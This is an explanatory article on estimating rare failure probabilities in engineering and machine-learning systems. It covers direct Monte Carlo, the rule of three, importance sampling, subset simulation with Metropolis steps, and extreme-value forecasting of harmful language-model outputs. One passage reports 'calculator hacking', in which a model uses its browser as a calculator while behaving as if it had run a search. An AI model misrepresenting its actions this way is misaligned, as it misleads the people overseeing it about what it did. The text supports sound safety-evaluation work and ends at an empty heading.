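# Estimating Rare Failures in Machine-Learning Systems with Subset Simulation and Sequential Importance Sampling

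## Why rare failures cannot simply be counted

Rare-event estimation is a field of statistics and engineering that estimates the probability of outcomes that ordinary testing almost never produces. Structural engineers use it to estimate how likely a tall building or a bridge is to fail in an earthquake, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to image classifiers, driving systems and language models. Two of its main methods are subset simulation and sequential importance sampling. In both, the tester starts with a population of ordinary test cases and moves it towards failure through increasingly severe outcomes, tracking how improbable each step was.

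The goal is to estimate the failure probability p, the chance that one test case drawn from a stated reference distribution produces the outcome that the tester has defined as failure. For a bridge, this distribution might describe ground motions and the strength of the steel; for a language model, it might describe users' prompts or the model's random choice of words. Most of the methods also need a severity score, a number that increases as an outcome approaches failure and keeps increasing as the failure gets worse. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the example of the displacement of a building's roof, with failure beginning at a maximum permitted value. Zuev notes that reliability engineers have worked on failure probabilities from about one in a hundred down to one in a billion.

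Probabilities that small matter when a system runs often enough. Tail risk is the risk from severe outcomes that are rare under ordinary conditions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that it is a concern for language models because, at billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) compares the thousands or perhaps millions of inputs tested before deployment with the billions a system receives afterwards.

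### The price of counting

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N independent cases from the reference distribution, run them all, and divide the number of failures by N. This method, called direct Monte Carlo, gives exactly p on average, but a single estimate can differ from p.

Score each case 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The mean of that score is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared score is also p, and the variance of one case is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent cases divides the variance by N. The standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean, which statisticians call the coefficient of variation and write δ, is then

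δ = √(p(1 − p)/N) ÷ p = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Np is the expected number of failures in the test. For rare failures, the relative error depends almost entirely on that number, and about a hundred failures give an error of 10% however rare the failure is. Solving the formula for the number of cases needed gives N = (1 − p)/(pδ²), which is about ten million when p = 0.00001 and δ = 0.1. If the failure rate is one in a billion, N rises to a hundred billion. Each case may need a long structural simulation in engineering, or a generated answer and a person or program to grade it when testing a language model.

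A major advantage of direct Monte Carlo is that its error formula does not depend on the number of input variables or the shape of the failure region. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, point out that even a fractal-like failure region would not increase the error. Engineers therefore still use the method to check more sophisticated ones when the failure probability is high enough for direct sampling to be practical.

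In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past conversations, replaced the old model's last reply with one from a candidate model, and counted the bad replies. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from several deployments, and they say the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even if all 1.3 million had gone into a single estimate, with one reply each, a behaviour at that rate would have appeared six or seven times on average, for which the formula gives a relative error of about 40%. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing at all in a run of a million.

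### When nothing goes wrong

The failure count is often zero. The estimate of p is then also zero, and using it in the error formula means dividing by zero. A better approach is to find the largest p for which a run with no failures would not be surprising.

If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in N cases is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very nearly 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If N is above 30 and none of the cases failed, the rule gives 3/N as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for p.

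A million clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure probability as high as three in a million, which at a billion queries a day would mean 3,000 failures daily. The true probability may be far lower, or zero, but we cannot tell from these tests. Lowering the upper limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. The rule also assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the reference distribution. A million light rewordings of the same hundred prompts do not count as a million independent tests, and clean results on a benchmark do not bound the failure rate on real users' requests.

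### Searching is a different task

Red teamers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and automated red teaming tries thousands of prompts and keeps refining the ones that come closest to causing a failure. This finds failures that random sampling would miss for years, but it does not give their probability. As Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, the search shifts sampling towards prompts that cause failures, so the share of failures among the prompts tried reflects how effective the search is. A good attack can succeed against a model that fails once in a thousand ordinary cases and against one that fails once in a billion, and the two transcripts may look alike.

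Formal verification, in which researchers try to prove that no input in a given range can break a stated rule, has a similar gap. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) discusses a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Such a network will almost certainly misclassify something, so learning that a counterexample exists does little to help the manufacturer decide whether to deploy it. The manufacturer needs to know how often the network misclassifies objects and whether that rate is tolerable.

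Searching for failures is no less valuable than estimating their probability. A developer can study and fix a concrete failure, and a tiny p under ordinary traffic does not protect against an attacker who chooses the input deliberately. Search results could also be converted into an estimate of p with simple arithmetic, if the search could reach every failing prompt and the exact probability of it producing each prompt were known.

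### Sampling where failures are common

That arithmetic is importance sampling. Write r(x) for the probability (or density) of case x under the reference distribution, and I(x) for the score that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Now pick another distribution q, the proposal distribution, under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

p = ∫ I(x) r(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [r(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

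The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from q, with each failure weighted by r(x)/q(x) instead of counted as 1. A failure that is a thousand times more common under q than in reality therefore counts as 1/1000.

A hypothetical system receives a corrupted input once in 10,000 times, fails on a fifth of the corrupted inputs, and never fails otherwise. Its failure probability is therefore p = 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002. A tester who corrupts half of the inputs must give each corrupted case a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 tests, about 500 inputs are corrupted and about 100 of them cause failures, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true value. The estimate's relative standard error is about 9.5%. Direct Monte Carlo would need more than five million tests to be as precise.

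Now suppose that the system also fails on one ordinary input in 100,000, and that the tester does not know this. The true p rises to about 0.00003. The 500 or so ordinary inputs in the tester's sample will almost never include one of these failures, so nearly every run still gives about 0.00002, with a reassuringly small spread. About one run in 200 catches one. That failure has a weight of about 2 (0.9999/0.5), so it adds 0.002 to the estimate and makes it roughly seventy times too high. The estimate is correct on average over endless runs, but it is too low in any run the tester is likely to see, and nothing in the results shows this.

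Beck and Zuev produced both kinds of trouble in a real computation. They took the Lorenz equations, a small system derived from a model of fluid convection, drove them with random noise, and defined failure as the trajectory leaving a certain ellipsoid. The noise histories that cause failure form two separate clusters, roughly mirror images of each other. Beck and Zuev ran each sampling scheme 100 times:

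| Where the samples came from | Mean estimate of p | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| The reference distribution (direct Monte Carlo) | 0.0034 | 17% |
| Around a randomly chosen failure and its mirror image | 0.0032 | 132.4% |
| Around the most probable failure found and its mirror image | 0.0034 | 8.3% |
| Around the most probable failure found, one side only | 0.0018 | 5.5% |

The last scheme has the smallest spread but underestimates the failure probability p by half. Comparison with direct Monte Carlo reveals this error because failures occur three times in a thousand here; at one in a hundred million, the comparison would take too much computation. Even the good scheme strongly underestimated p when Beck and Zuev lengthened the noise history from 10 random variables to 100.

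Language models make the problem worse because an answer may run to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the weight of a whole answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of nearly 14,000. The paper uses "under-coverage" to describe a proposal distribution that gives too little probability to failures that matter under the original model.

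The ideal proposal distribution would be the reference distribution restricted to failures. Every sample from it would be a failure with weight exactly p, so one sample would be enough. But writing down its density requires knowing p, the probability we are trying to estimate. Sequential importance sampling approaches this distribution through a series of intermediate distributions.

### Going by way of less rare outcomes

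Zuev uses coin flips to illustrate how to estimate the probability of a rare event. Twenty heads in a row has a probability of about one in a million, so waiting for it to happen is impractical. But the run has to pass through one head, then two, then three, and each further head has a probability of one half given the heads before it, which is easy to measure. Multiplying the twenty halves gives the probability of the full run.

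For a system with a severity score, thresholds below the failure threshold take the place of the shorter runs of heads. Call these the intermediate levels, and let F₁, F₂ and so on up to F_m be the events of passing each one, with F_m the failure itself. No case can pass a higher level without passing the lower ones, so

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}),

where the bar means "given that". Each factor is a level probability, and practitioners often place the levels so that it comes to 0.1. Five such factors make 0.00001.

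Estimating the probability in levels can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. If a tester could draw n independent cases at every level, the squared relative error of each factor would be 0.9/(0.1n) = 9/n. For a product of independent estimates, these squared errors roughly add up, giving 45/n over five levels. An overall error of 10% then requires n = 4,500, or 22,500 cases in total, compared with ten million for direct Monte Carlo. In practice, more cases are needed because those at the later levels are not independent.

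The idea comes from nuclear physics. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, used sampling to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield. In 1951, Kahn and T. E. Harris described a scheme that splits a simulated particle in two whenever it enters a more important region, gives each copy half the weight, and follows the copies separately. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes their description. The scheme grew into a family of methods called multilevel splitting, which includes subset simulation.

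### Making new cases with a Metropolis step

Splitting a particle works because the rest of its path is still random, so the two copies go different ways. A finished test case, such as an image or a fixed set of material strengths, has no random steps left, so copying it only produces a duplicate. The tester needs new cases that follow the reference distribution restricted to cases that pass the current level. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) generates them by making small random changes to existing cases and using a rule to accept or reject each change. The oldest such rule is the Metropolis algorithm.

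Suppose each case is a single number x, the reference distribution is the standard normal distribution, and the current level is x > 1.5. The case x = 2.0 has passed this level. A step goes as follows.

1. Add a random amount, as likely to be positive as negative. Say the candidate is 2.3.
2. Divide the height of the bell curve at the candidate by its height at the current value: exp(−2.3²/2)/exp(−2.0²/2) ≈ 0.52. The candidate is about half as probable as the current value, so accept it with probability 0.52. A ratio above 1 would mean certain acceptance at this stage.
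3. Check the level. Since 2.3 is above 1.5, an accepted candidate becomes the next case. After a rejection at either stage, 2.0 stays and goes into the list a second time.

Had the candidate been 1.4, it would have got through the second stage with ease, being more probable than 2.0, and failed the third.

If a population already has the right distribution, the rule preserves it. Between any two permitted values, the rule accepts moves towards the rarer one less often, which exactly offsets the larger number of cases starting from the more common one. The calculation uses only the ratio of the probability densities at the two values, so the tester doesn't need the total probability of passing the level, which is unknown.

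The second stage distinguishes this method from a search. A red teamer would accept every change that brought the case closer to failure, but the Metropolis rule rejects many of them because they lead to improbable cases, so the sample still follows the reference distribution. The drawback is that the cases are correlated. Each new case resembles the one it came from, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent draws.

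## Defining the failure, its severity and what is random

Before running any of these methods, a tester has to decide what changes from one test to the next, how likely each change is, and how bad an outcome must be to count as a failure. Those decisions determine the failure probability p, which the algorithm then estimates. Two testers who make different decisions can get very different but correct estimates for the same model.

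### What changes from test to test

A language model's answer depends on the prompt and usually also on chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The behavior of an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, also depends on its environment, including the files it finds, the replies other programs send, and whether the connection holds.

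Suppose a hypothetical agent frees up disk space for a company, and a failure means deleting the only backup. One request in 10,000 is ambiguous ("remove everything old") and the rest are clear. When its tools work, the agent deletes the backup once in ten million clear requests and once in fifty ambiguous ones, but never under greedy decoding. In one run out of 1,000, the tool that lists files times out and returns an empty list, and the agent then deletes the backup one time in ten.

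| What varies | What the tester holds fixed | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | A clear request, working tools | 0.0000001 |
| Choice of tokens | An ambiguous request, working tools | 0.02 |
| Request | Greedy decoding, working tools | 0 |
| Request and choice of tokens | Working tools | 0.0000021 |
| Choice of tokens and state of the tools | A clear request | 0.0001 |

All five rows describe the same agent. A tester who used greedy decoding and working tools would report that it never fails.

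Published studies of language models differ in the same way. Eshra and colleagues draw random prompts and use greedy decoding for most of their models, so for those models the probabilities reflect only variation in the prompt. Yang and colleagues hold one prompt fixed and study the random choice of tokens, as does *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A fixed-prompt estimate can show that one prompt leads to disaster once in a billion answers, but not how often users send similar prompts.

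A sampler can also work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally between reading a prompt and choosing a token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this with a form of multilevel splitting. Activations suit such methods because they can change by any small amount, whereas a prompt must change by at least one token. The sampler could end up with activations that no real prompt would produce, so the paper's sampling rule includes a term that keeps them close to those typical of the input distribution.

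### Where the reference distribution comes from

When only the sampled tokens vary, the model provides the reference distribution, since it computes the probability of every token. A reference distribution over prompts is harder to define because nobody has a formula for the probability that users will type a given prompt. A tester can either sample real conversations or construct an artificial distribution.

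OpenAI's deployment simulation takes the first route. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew past conversations uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, had an unreleased model write new replies, and had another model check each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

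Across 60 such forecasts for three GPT-5-series models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the newest, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the categories developers most need to know about.

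The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. A tester with a good sample of prompts can therefore still get p badly wrong by treating the environment as fixed.

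Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on the traffic sampled. The ChatGPT sample leaves out enterprise customers, developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and conversations with file attachments. When they replaced this sample with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

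Because the simulation counts failures, it becomes less precise as they become rarer. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect any kind of misbehaviour nobody has yet named if it appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. They estimate that the lowest rate they can reliably detect is about one in 35,000. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about one in 200. For rarer failures they suggest importance sampling, which draws risky conversations more often than they occur. This would still miss failures that arise only when a model has new abilities or tools that the old conversations never involve.

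An artificial distribution requires no private data, and a tester can sample from it as often as necessary. But p then doesn't measure how often users will encounter the failure. Eshra and colleagues build their random prompts using a second language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore call their results "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as deployment rates. Such estimates are still useful for comparing models under the same distribution.

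### Why a yes-or-no label is not enough

Counting failures requires only a yes-or-no label for each outcome, but subset simulation and most related methods need a graded score. Subset simulation typically begins with about 1,000 ordinary cases and sets the first intermediate level at the score that the top tenth of them reach. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, and the failure probability is one in a million, all 1,000 cases will almost certainly score 0, so there is no top tenth to select. The tester can then only keep drawing cases until one fails, which is direct Monte Carlo.

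A severity score ranks the cases that did not fail, which a pass/fail label treats as equal. The tester also has to choose the threshold at which failure begins. Changing this threshold changes the failure probability p, whereas changing an intermediate level affects only the precision of the estimate and the computation it requires. Eshra and colleagues, for example, score a response by its length and set the threshold for a runaway answer at 20,000 tokens; a threshold of 30,000 would define a rarer failure.

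Length is an easy case. A harder one is Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. It is clear whether the data was deleted, but there is no obvious scale for how close a harmless run came to deleting it.

### The ideal score

For a case that unfolds in steps, the ideal score is the probability that it ends in failure given everything that has happened so far, known as the committor function. In Zuev's example of twenty heads in a row, this score starts at about one in a million, doubles with every head, and drops to zero at the first tail.

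For a language model, write g(y₁…y_ℓ) for the ideal score after the tokens y₁ to y_ℓ. It is the average of the scores one token later:

g(y₁…y_ℓ) = Σ p(u | y₁…y_ℓ) × g(y₁…y_ℓ u),

where the sum runs over every possible next token u, and g is 1 or 0 once the answer is complete. Yang and colleagues point out that using this formula means following every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which already allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

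They also raise a more basic objection. Before the model has produced any tokens, the ideal score is the probability p that its answer will be a failure, so anyone who could compute the score would already know p. Training another model to predict the score runs into the same difficulty, because ordinary runs produce only about one failure in every 1/p attempts. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, had already made the central point about randomly moving physical systems, where the ideal score is called the committor and its value at the starting position is the probability being sought.

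The ideal score is still useful as a standard of comparison. *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2018) gives error formulas for adaptive multilevel splitting, a version of splitting that sets its levels as it runs. With a large number n of trajectories and the ideal score, the squared relative error of the estimate is about −ln(p)/n. With any other score it is at most 2(1 − p)/(pn), which is twice the figure for direct Monte Carlo with n cases. For p = 0.000001, these come to about 14/n and 2,000,000/n. A splitting run simulates more than n trajectories in total, so the formulas do not compare computing effort exactly, but they show how much the error can depend on the score.

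A useless score wastes the tester's effort, but the upper limit keeps the variance from growing without bound. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) contrasts this with importance sampling, where a poor proposal distribution can make the variance infinite.

### Substitutes for the ideal score

Engineers can often use a physical margin, such as the distance between two vehicles at their closest point or the difference between the load on a beam and the load it can bear. An image classifier picks the label with the highest logit, or raw score, so the equivalent margin is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the correct one. This margin is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. For text, a tester can have a second model grade each answer on a scale, although the grader's errors then become part of the definition of failure.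 The tester can also use the probability that the tested model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

Some researchers learn the score from data. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) approximates the committor from data on how a system moves and uses the approximation as the score for splitting. Adaptive multilevel splitting is unbiased for any score function, so an inaccurate approximation does not bias the estimate, but its accuracy does affect how much estimates vary between runs.

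A score that seems natural can give very inaccurate estimates. Bréhier and Lelièvre simulated a quantity that moves randomly but is pulled back towards zero. They defined failure as a trajectory ending above 3, which has a probability of about 0.000011. The obvious score is the quantity's current value, and splitting continues until every trajectory has been above 3 at some point. But a trajectory can pass 3 early and then fall back. In one experiment with 10,000 runs of 100 trajectories each, 51% of the runs had no trajectory that ended above 3, so they returned an estimate of zero.

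Bréhier and Lelièvre then used a score that keeps rising after the quantity passes 3. The later in the run the quantity is still above 3, the higher the score. None of the estimates was zero, and the variance fell by a third, although it was still about 13 times the theoretical minimum. A score based on a language model's most alarming sentence has the same problem when the model begins to comply with a dangerous request and then refuses.

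When no natural scale exists, Yang and colleagues define failure by a yes-or-no label and use a separate score only to guide the search. They want the score to vary among harmless runs, rise as failure becomes more likely and, most importantly, be high for every important way of failing. Their example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A score that is high for any such command also picks up attempts made without the permissions, which wastes some samples but doesn't count them as failures because the label later excludes them. A score tuned to one form of the command could steer the search away from the others, probably making the estimate too low. Bréhier and Lelièvre's splitting method similarly requires every failure to score above the highest intermediate level.

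### From one query to a million

A tiny failure probability per query can still mean a large risk in use. The rule of three started from the chance of no failures in n independent cases, (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.000001 and n = 1,000,000, this is very nearly 1 − 1/e, or 63%. It is about 10% for 100,000 queries and over 99% for five million.

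The formula holds even though some queries are much more dangerous than others, as long as each query is an independent draw from the reference distribution, because p is an average over that distribution. For a particular list of queries with failure probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Failures are not independent when many queries share a cause of failure. Suppose a company releases a faulty update on one day in 10,000, one query in 100 fails on that day, and no query fails otherwise. The average failure probability is again 0.000001. At a million queries a day, the formula gives a 63% chance of a failure on any given day. The true chance is one in 10,000, but a day with a faulty update has about 10,000 failures. The expected number of failures per day is one in both cases, so a company could know the right average, plan for occasional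 single failures, and be unprepared for thousands in one day.

Attackers break a different assumption, that queries come from the reference distribution. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it repeatedly.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Subset simulation and importance sampling generate new cases in or near the failure region. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's randomly sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in 10,000 even if every answer the tester has seen was harmless. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how high those probabilities will be.

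They convert each elicitation probability P into a score ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises as P rises. They then draw on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the theory allows only three shapes for the far tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, for which the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

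ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, for large ψ.

They fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test and extend the line.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 0.002. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 is 10^−1.78, or about 0.017, and it can be calculated without running those 100,000 queries.

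To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, all designed to extract harmful instructions. The reference distribution therefore contains only attempted misuse. In most experiments, they measured a query's elicitation probability as the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

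The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been off by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries had an average error of 2.4 orders. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, which matters because underestimates give the developer false reassurance.

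Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. They used 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that would make the answer useful to an attacker. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the elicitation probabilities there were larger and easier to forecast. Sampling hundreds of answers per query takes a lot of compute, and they suggest importance sampling to reduce this.

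Jones and colleagues' largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and both came from the same distribution of queries. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but had no data at that scale to check this. The line is fitted to ten points, so it depends on which queries happen to be in the test sample. And if only one query in a million can trigger a particular kind of failure, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly contain none of them, and the fitted line will not reflect that failure.

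## Running subset simulation step by step

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) to calculate small failure probabilities for structures with many uncertain properties and loads. They wrote the failure probability as a product of level probabilities and used Metropolis steps to produce the cases for each level. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) mentions a very similar earlier algorithm with a different statistical purpose.

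A problem with a known answer makes the steps easy to check. In this example, each case is a single number x drawn from the standard normal distribution, the severity score is x, and a failure is any case where x exceeds 4. The failure probability p is then 0.0000317, or about one in 31,600.

### Setting the first level

The run begins like direct Monte Carlo. The tester draws n = 1,000 independent values and scores them. There is only a 3% chance that any of them exceeds 4, so the tester sorts them by score and selects the highest tenth. This fraction is the level probability p0, here 0.1. The first intermediate level is halfway between the 100th and 101st highest scores.

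Ideally this level would be 1.28, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds one time in ten. In a real run of this size, it is typically within about 0.05 of that, so the true chance of exceeding it is between about 0.09 and 0.11, but the algorithm records 0.1 regardless. The number of samples above the level is always 100, so random variation between runs changes the level instead of the count, which is what would vary if the threshold were fixed. If a sample contains too many high values, the level will be too high, which raises the final estimate too.

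### Refilling the population

The tester keeps the 100 highest values as seeds for the next population and discards the other 900. The seeds are already a correctly distributed sample of values above the level, because they came from the reference distribution and the tester selected them only by score. But 100 seeds are too few to place the next level accurately.

Each seed starts a Markov chain of nine Metropolis steps. At each step the tester proposes a small change, accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the probability densities, and then rejects any candidate that is not above 1.28. After either kind of rejection, the tester records the current value again. With the seeds included, the 100 chains of ten values bring the population back to 1,000. MCMC users normally discard the first part of a chain, while it is still moving away from an arbitrary starting point. Here the tester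 can keep every value because the seeds already follow the distribution that the chains are meant to sample.

An engineering case may have a thousand variables instead of one. In the version Zuev describes, the tester applies the density check to each variable separately, combines the results into one candidate, and runs the structural model once to check the level.

The tester then sorts the new population, sets the second level at the lowest value in the top tenth, and repeats the procedure. The ideal levels are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, which a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

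### When to stop

Before setting each new level, the tester counts the failures in the current population. The run stops when failures make up at least a fraction p0 of the population, which here means at least 100 failures.

| Population of 1,000 | New evaluations | Expected number above 4 | Next ideal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.28 |
| Values above 1.28 | 900 | 0.3 | 2.33 |
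| Values above 2.33 | 900 | 3 | 3.09 |
| Values above 3.09 | 900 | 32 | 3.72 |
| Values above 3.72 | 900 | 317 | None: the run stops |

The 32 failures among the values above 3.09 would already allow a rough estimate of 0.001 × 0.032. The stopping rule requires another level because a fraction based on so few failures is imprecise. That level replaces 0.032 with the product of 0.1 and a final fraction of about 0.317.

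The product formula for p has m factors, one for each intermediate level and one for the failure itself. The way the tester places the levels sets each of the first m − 1 factors to p0, so only the last one has to come from a count. With n_F failures in the last population,

estimate of p = p0^(m−1) × n_F/n.

In the example, m is 5, and the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 317/1,000 = 0.0000317. The run takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 evaluations of the severity score. With the same number of evaluations, direct Monte Carlo would produce 0.15 failures on average, and about six runs in seven would produce none.

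In pseudocode:

```
cases ← n independent draws from the reference distribution
score every case
j ← 0                              (number of levels set so far)
repeat:
    f ← number of cases that fail
    if f ≥ p0 × n:  return p0^j × f/n
    b ← midpoint of the scores ranked p0 × n and p0 × n + 1
    seeds ← the p0 × n highest-scoring cases
    cases ← empty list
    for each seed x:
        add x to cases
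        repeat 1/p0 − 1 times:
            y ← candidate near x, after the density check
            if score(y) > b:  x ← y
            add x to cases
    j ← j + 1
```

Making the failure ten times rarer adds one level, or 900 evaluations, whereas direct Monte Carlo would need ten times as many cases. Zuev estimated the probability that the sum of two standard normal variables exceeds 9. The true value is about one in ten billion. With p0 = 0.1 and 1,000 cases per level, the run used nine levels, took 9,100 evaluations and gave an estimate of 1.58 in ten billion. That is 58% too high, but direct Monte Carlo with the same number of evaluations would find a failure in about one run in a million.

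The basic loop never stops if failure is impossible. Suppose x in the example could never exceed 3.9. The fourth level would then be at about 3.62, the fifth at 3.85 and the sixth at 3.895, and later levels would keep getting closer to 3.9. Webb and colleagues faced this problem with neural networks that may have no failing inputs in the range under test. They set a minimum probability in advance, and the algorithm stops and returns zero when the running product falls below it. Every further factor is at most 1, so a longer run could only have given an estimate below that minimum. The true probability could still be higher than the minimum if the run missed the failures.

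If many cases tie at the score used as the level, it may be impossible to select exactly the top tenth. The pseudocode of Webb and colleagues therefore records the fraction of cases that reached the level instead of assuming that it equals p0. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting*, attach a random number to every case and use it to rank cases with equal scores.

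### Why the climb does not inflate the estimate

Almost four-fifths of the 4,600 evaluations go to candidates that start from a value above 1.28. In the last stage, every candidate starts from a value above 3.72, which ordinary sampling reaches once in 10,000 draws. Each candidate is a small change to a case that has already passed the current level, so many candidates pass it too. The highest-scoring ones become the seeds for the next level.

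The final population contains 317 failures, but each represents only a small share of the total probability. Each of the original 1,000 values represents a thousandth of the total. Each value in the population above 1.28 represents a tenth of that, and each value in the population above 3.72 represents one ten-millionth of the total. Multiplying one ten-millionth by 317 gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0000317. These shares serve the same purpose as the weights in importance sampling, but the tester doesn't have to write down a proposal distribution.

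The density check matters because the factors in the estimate are correct only if each population has the right distribution above its level. If a tester skipped the check and accepted every candidate above the level, chains starting just above 1.28 would drift upwards. With normally distributed steps with a standard deviation of 1, as in Zuev's examples, about a fifth of the second population would already be above 4. The run would then stop and return about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, roughly 600 times the true value.

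### The rest of the curve, and the failures themselves

A single run estimates the probability of exceeding any severity up to the failure threshold, and somewhat beyond it. In a population that has passed j levels, the estimated probability of exceeding the i-th highest score is p0^j × i/n. For example, about 233 of the 1,000 values above 3.09 should be above 3.5, so the estimated probability of exceeding 3.5 is 0.001 × 0.233 = 0.000233. A tester who later lowers the failure threshold from 4 to 3.5 needs no new evaluations. The estimate for a threshold of 4.5, 0.0000034, is less precise because only about 34 values in the last population exceed 4.5.

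The curve also gives the severity for a chosen probability. For example, the severity exceeded once in 10,000 cases is the fourth level, 3.72.

Zuev drew such a curve for the sum of 1,000 standard normal variables, using 3,000 cases per level and 100 runs. The average subset simulation estimate nearly matched the true curve up to a threshold of 200, where the probability is about one in eight billion. Direct Monte Carlo with the same number of evaluations was accurate for probabilities above one in a thousand but became unreliable below one in 100,000.

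A run also produces examples of failures, roughly in proportion to how often each would occur under the reference distribution. In the normal example, failures average about 4.23 and nine in ten are below 4.5, so most only just cross the threshold, which a search for the worst outcome would not show. The tester can average any other quantity over these failures, such as how often a particular component was overloaded when a building failed. Webb and colleagues suggest that developers could use the failing inputs to train a more robust network. The 317 failures are not independent, however, because some are exact repeats and many others descend from the same seed.

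The populations at lower levels contain near misses. Someone investigating how failures develop can compare the cases above 2.33 with those above 3.09 to see what changed as severity rose.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

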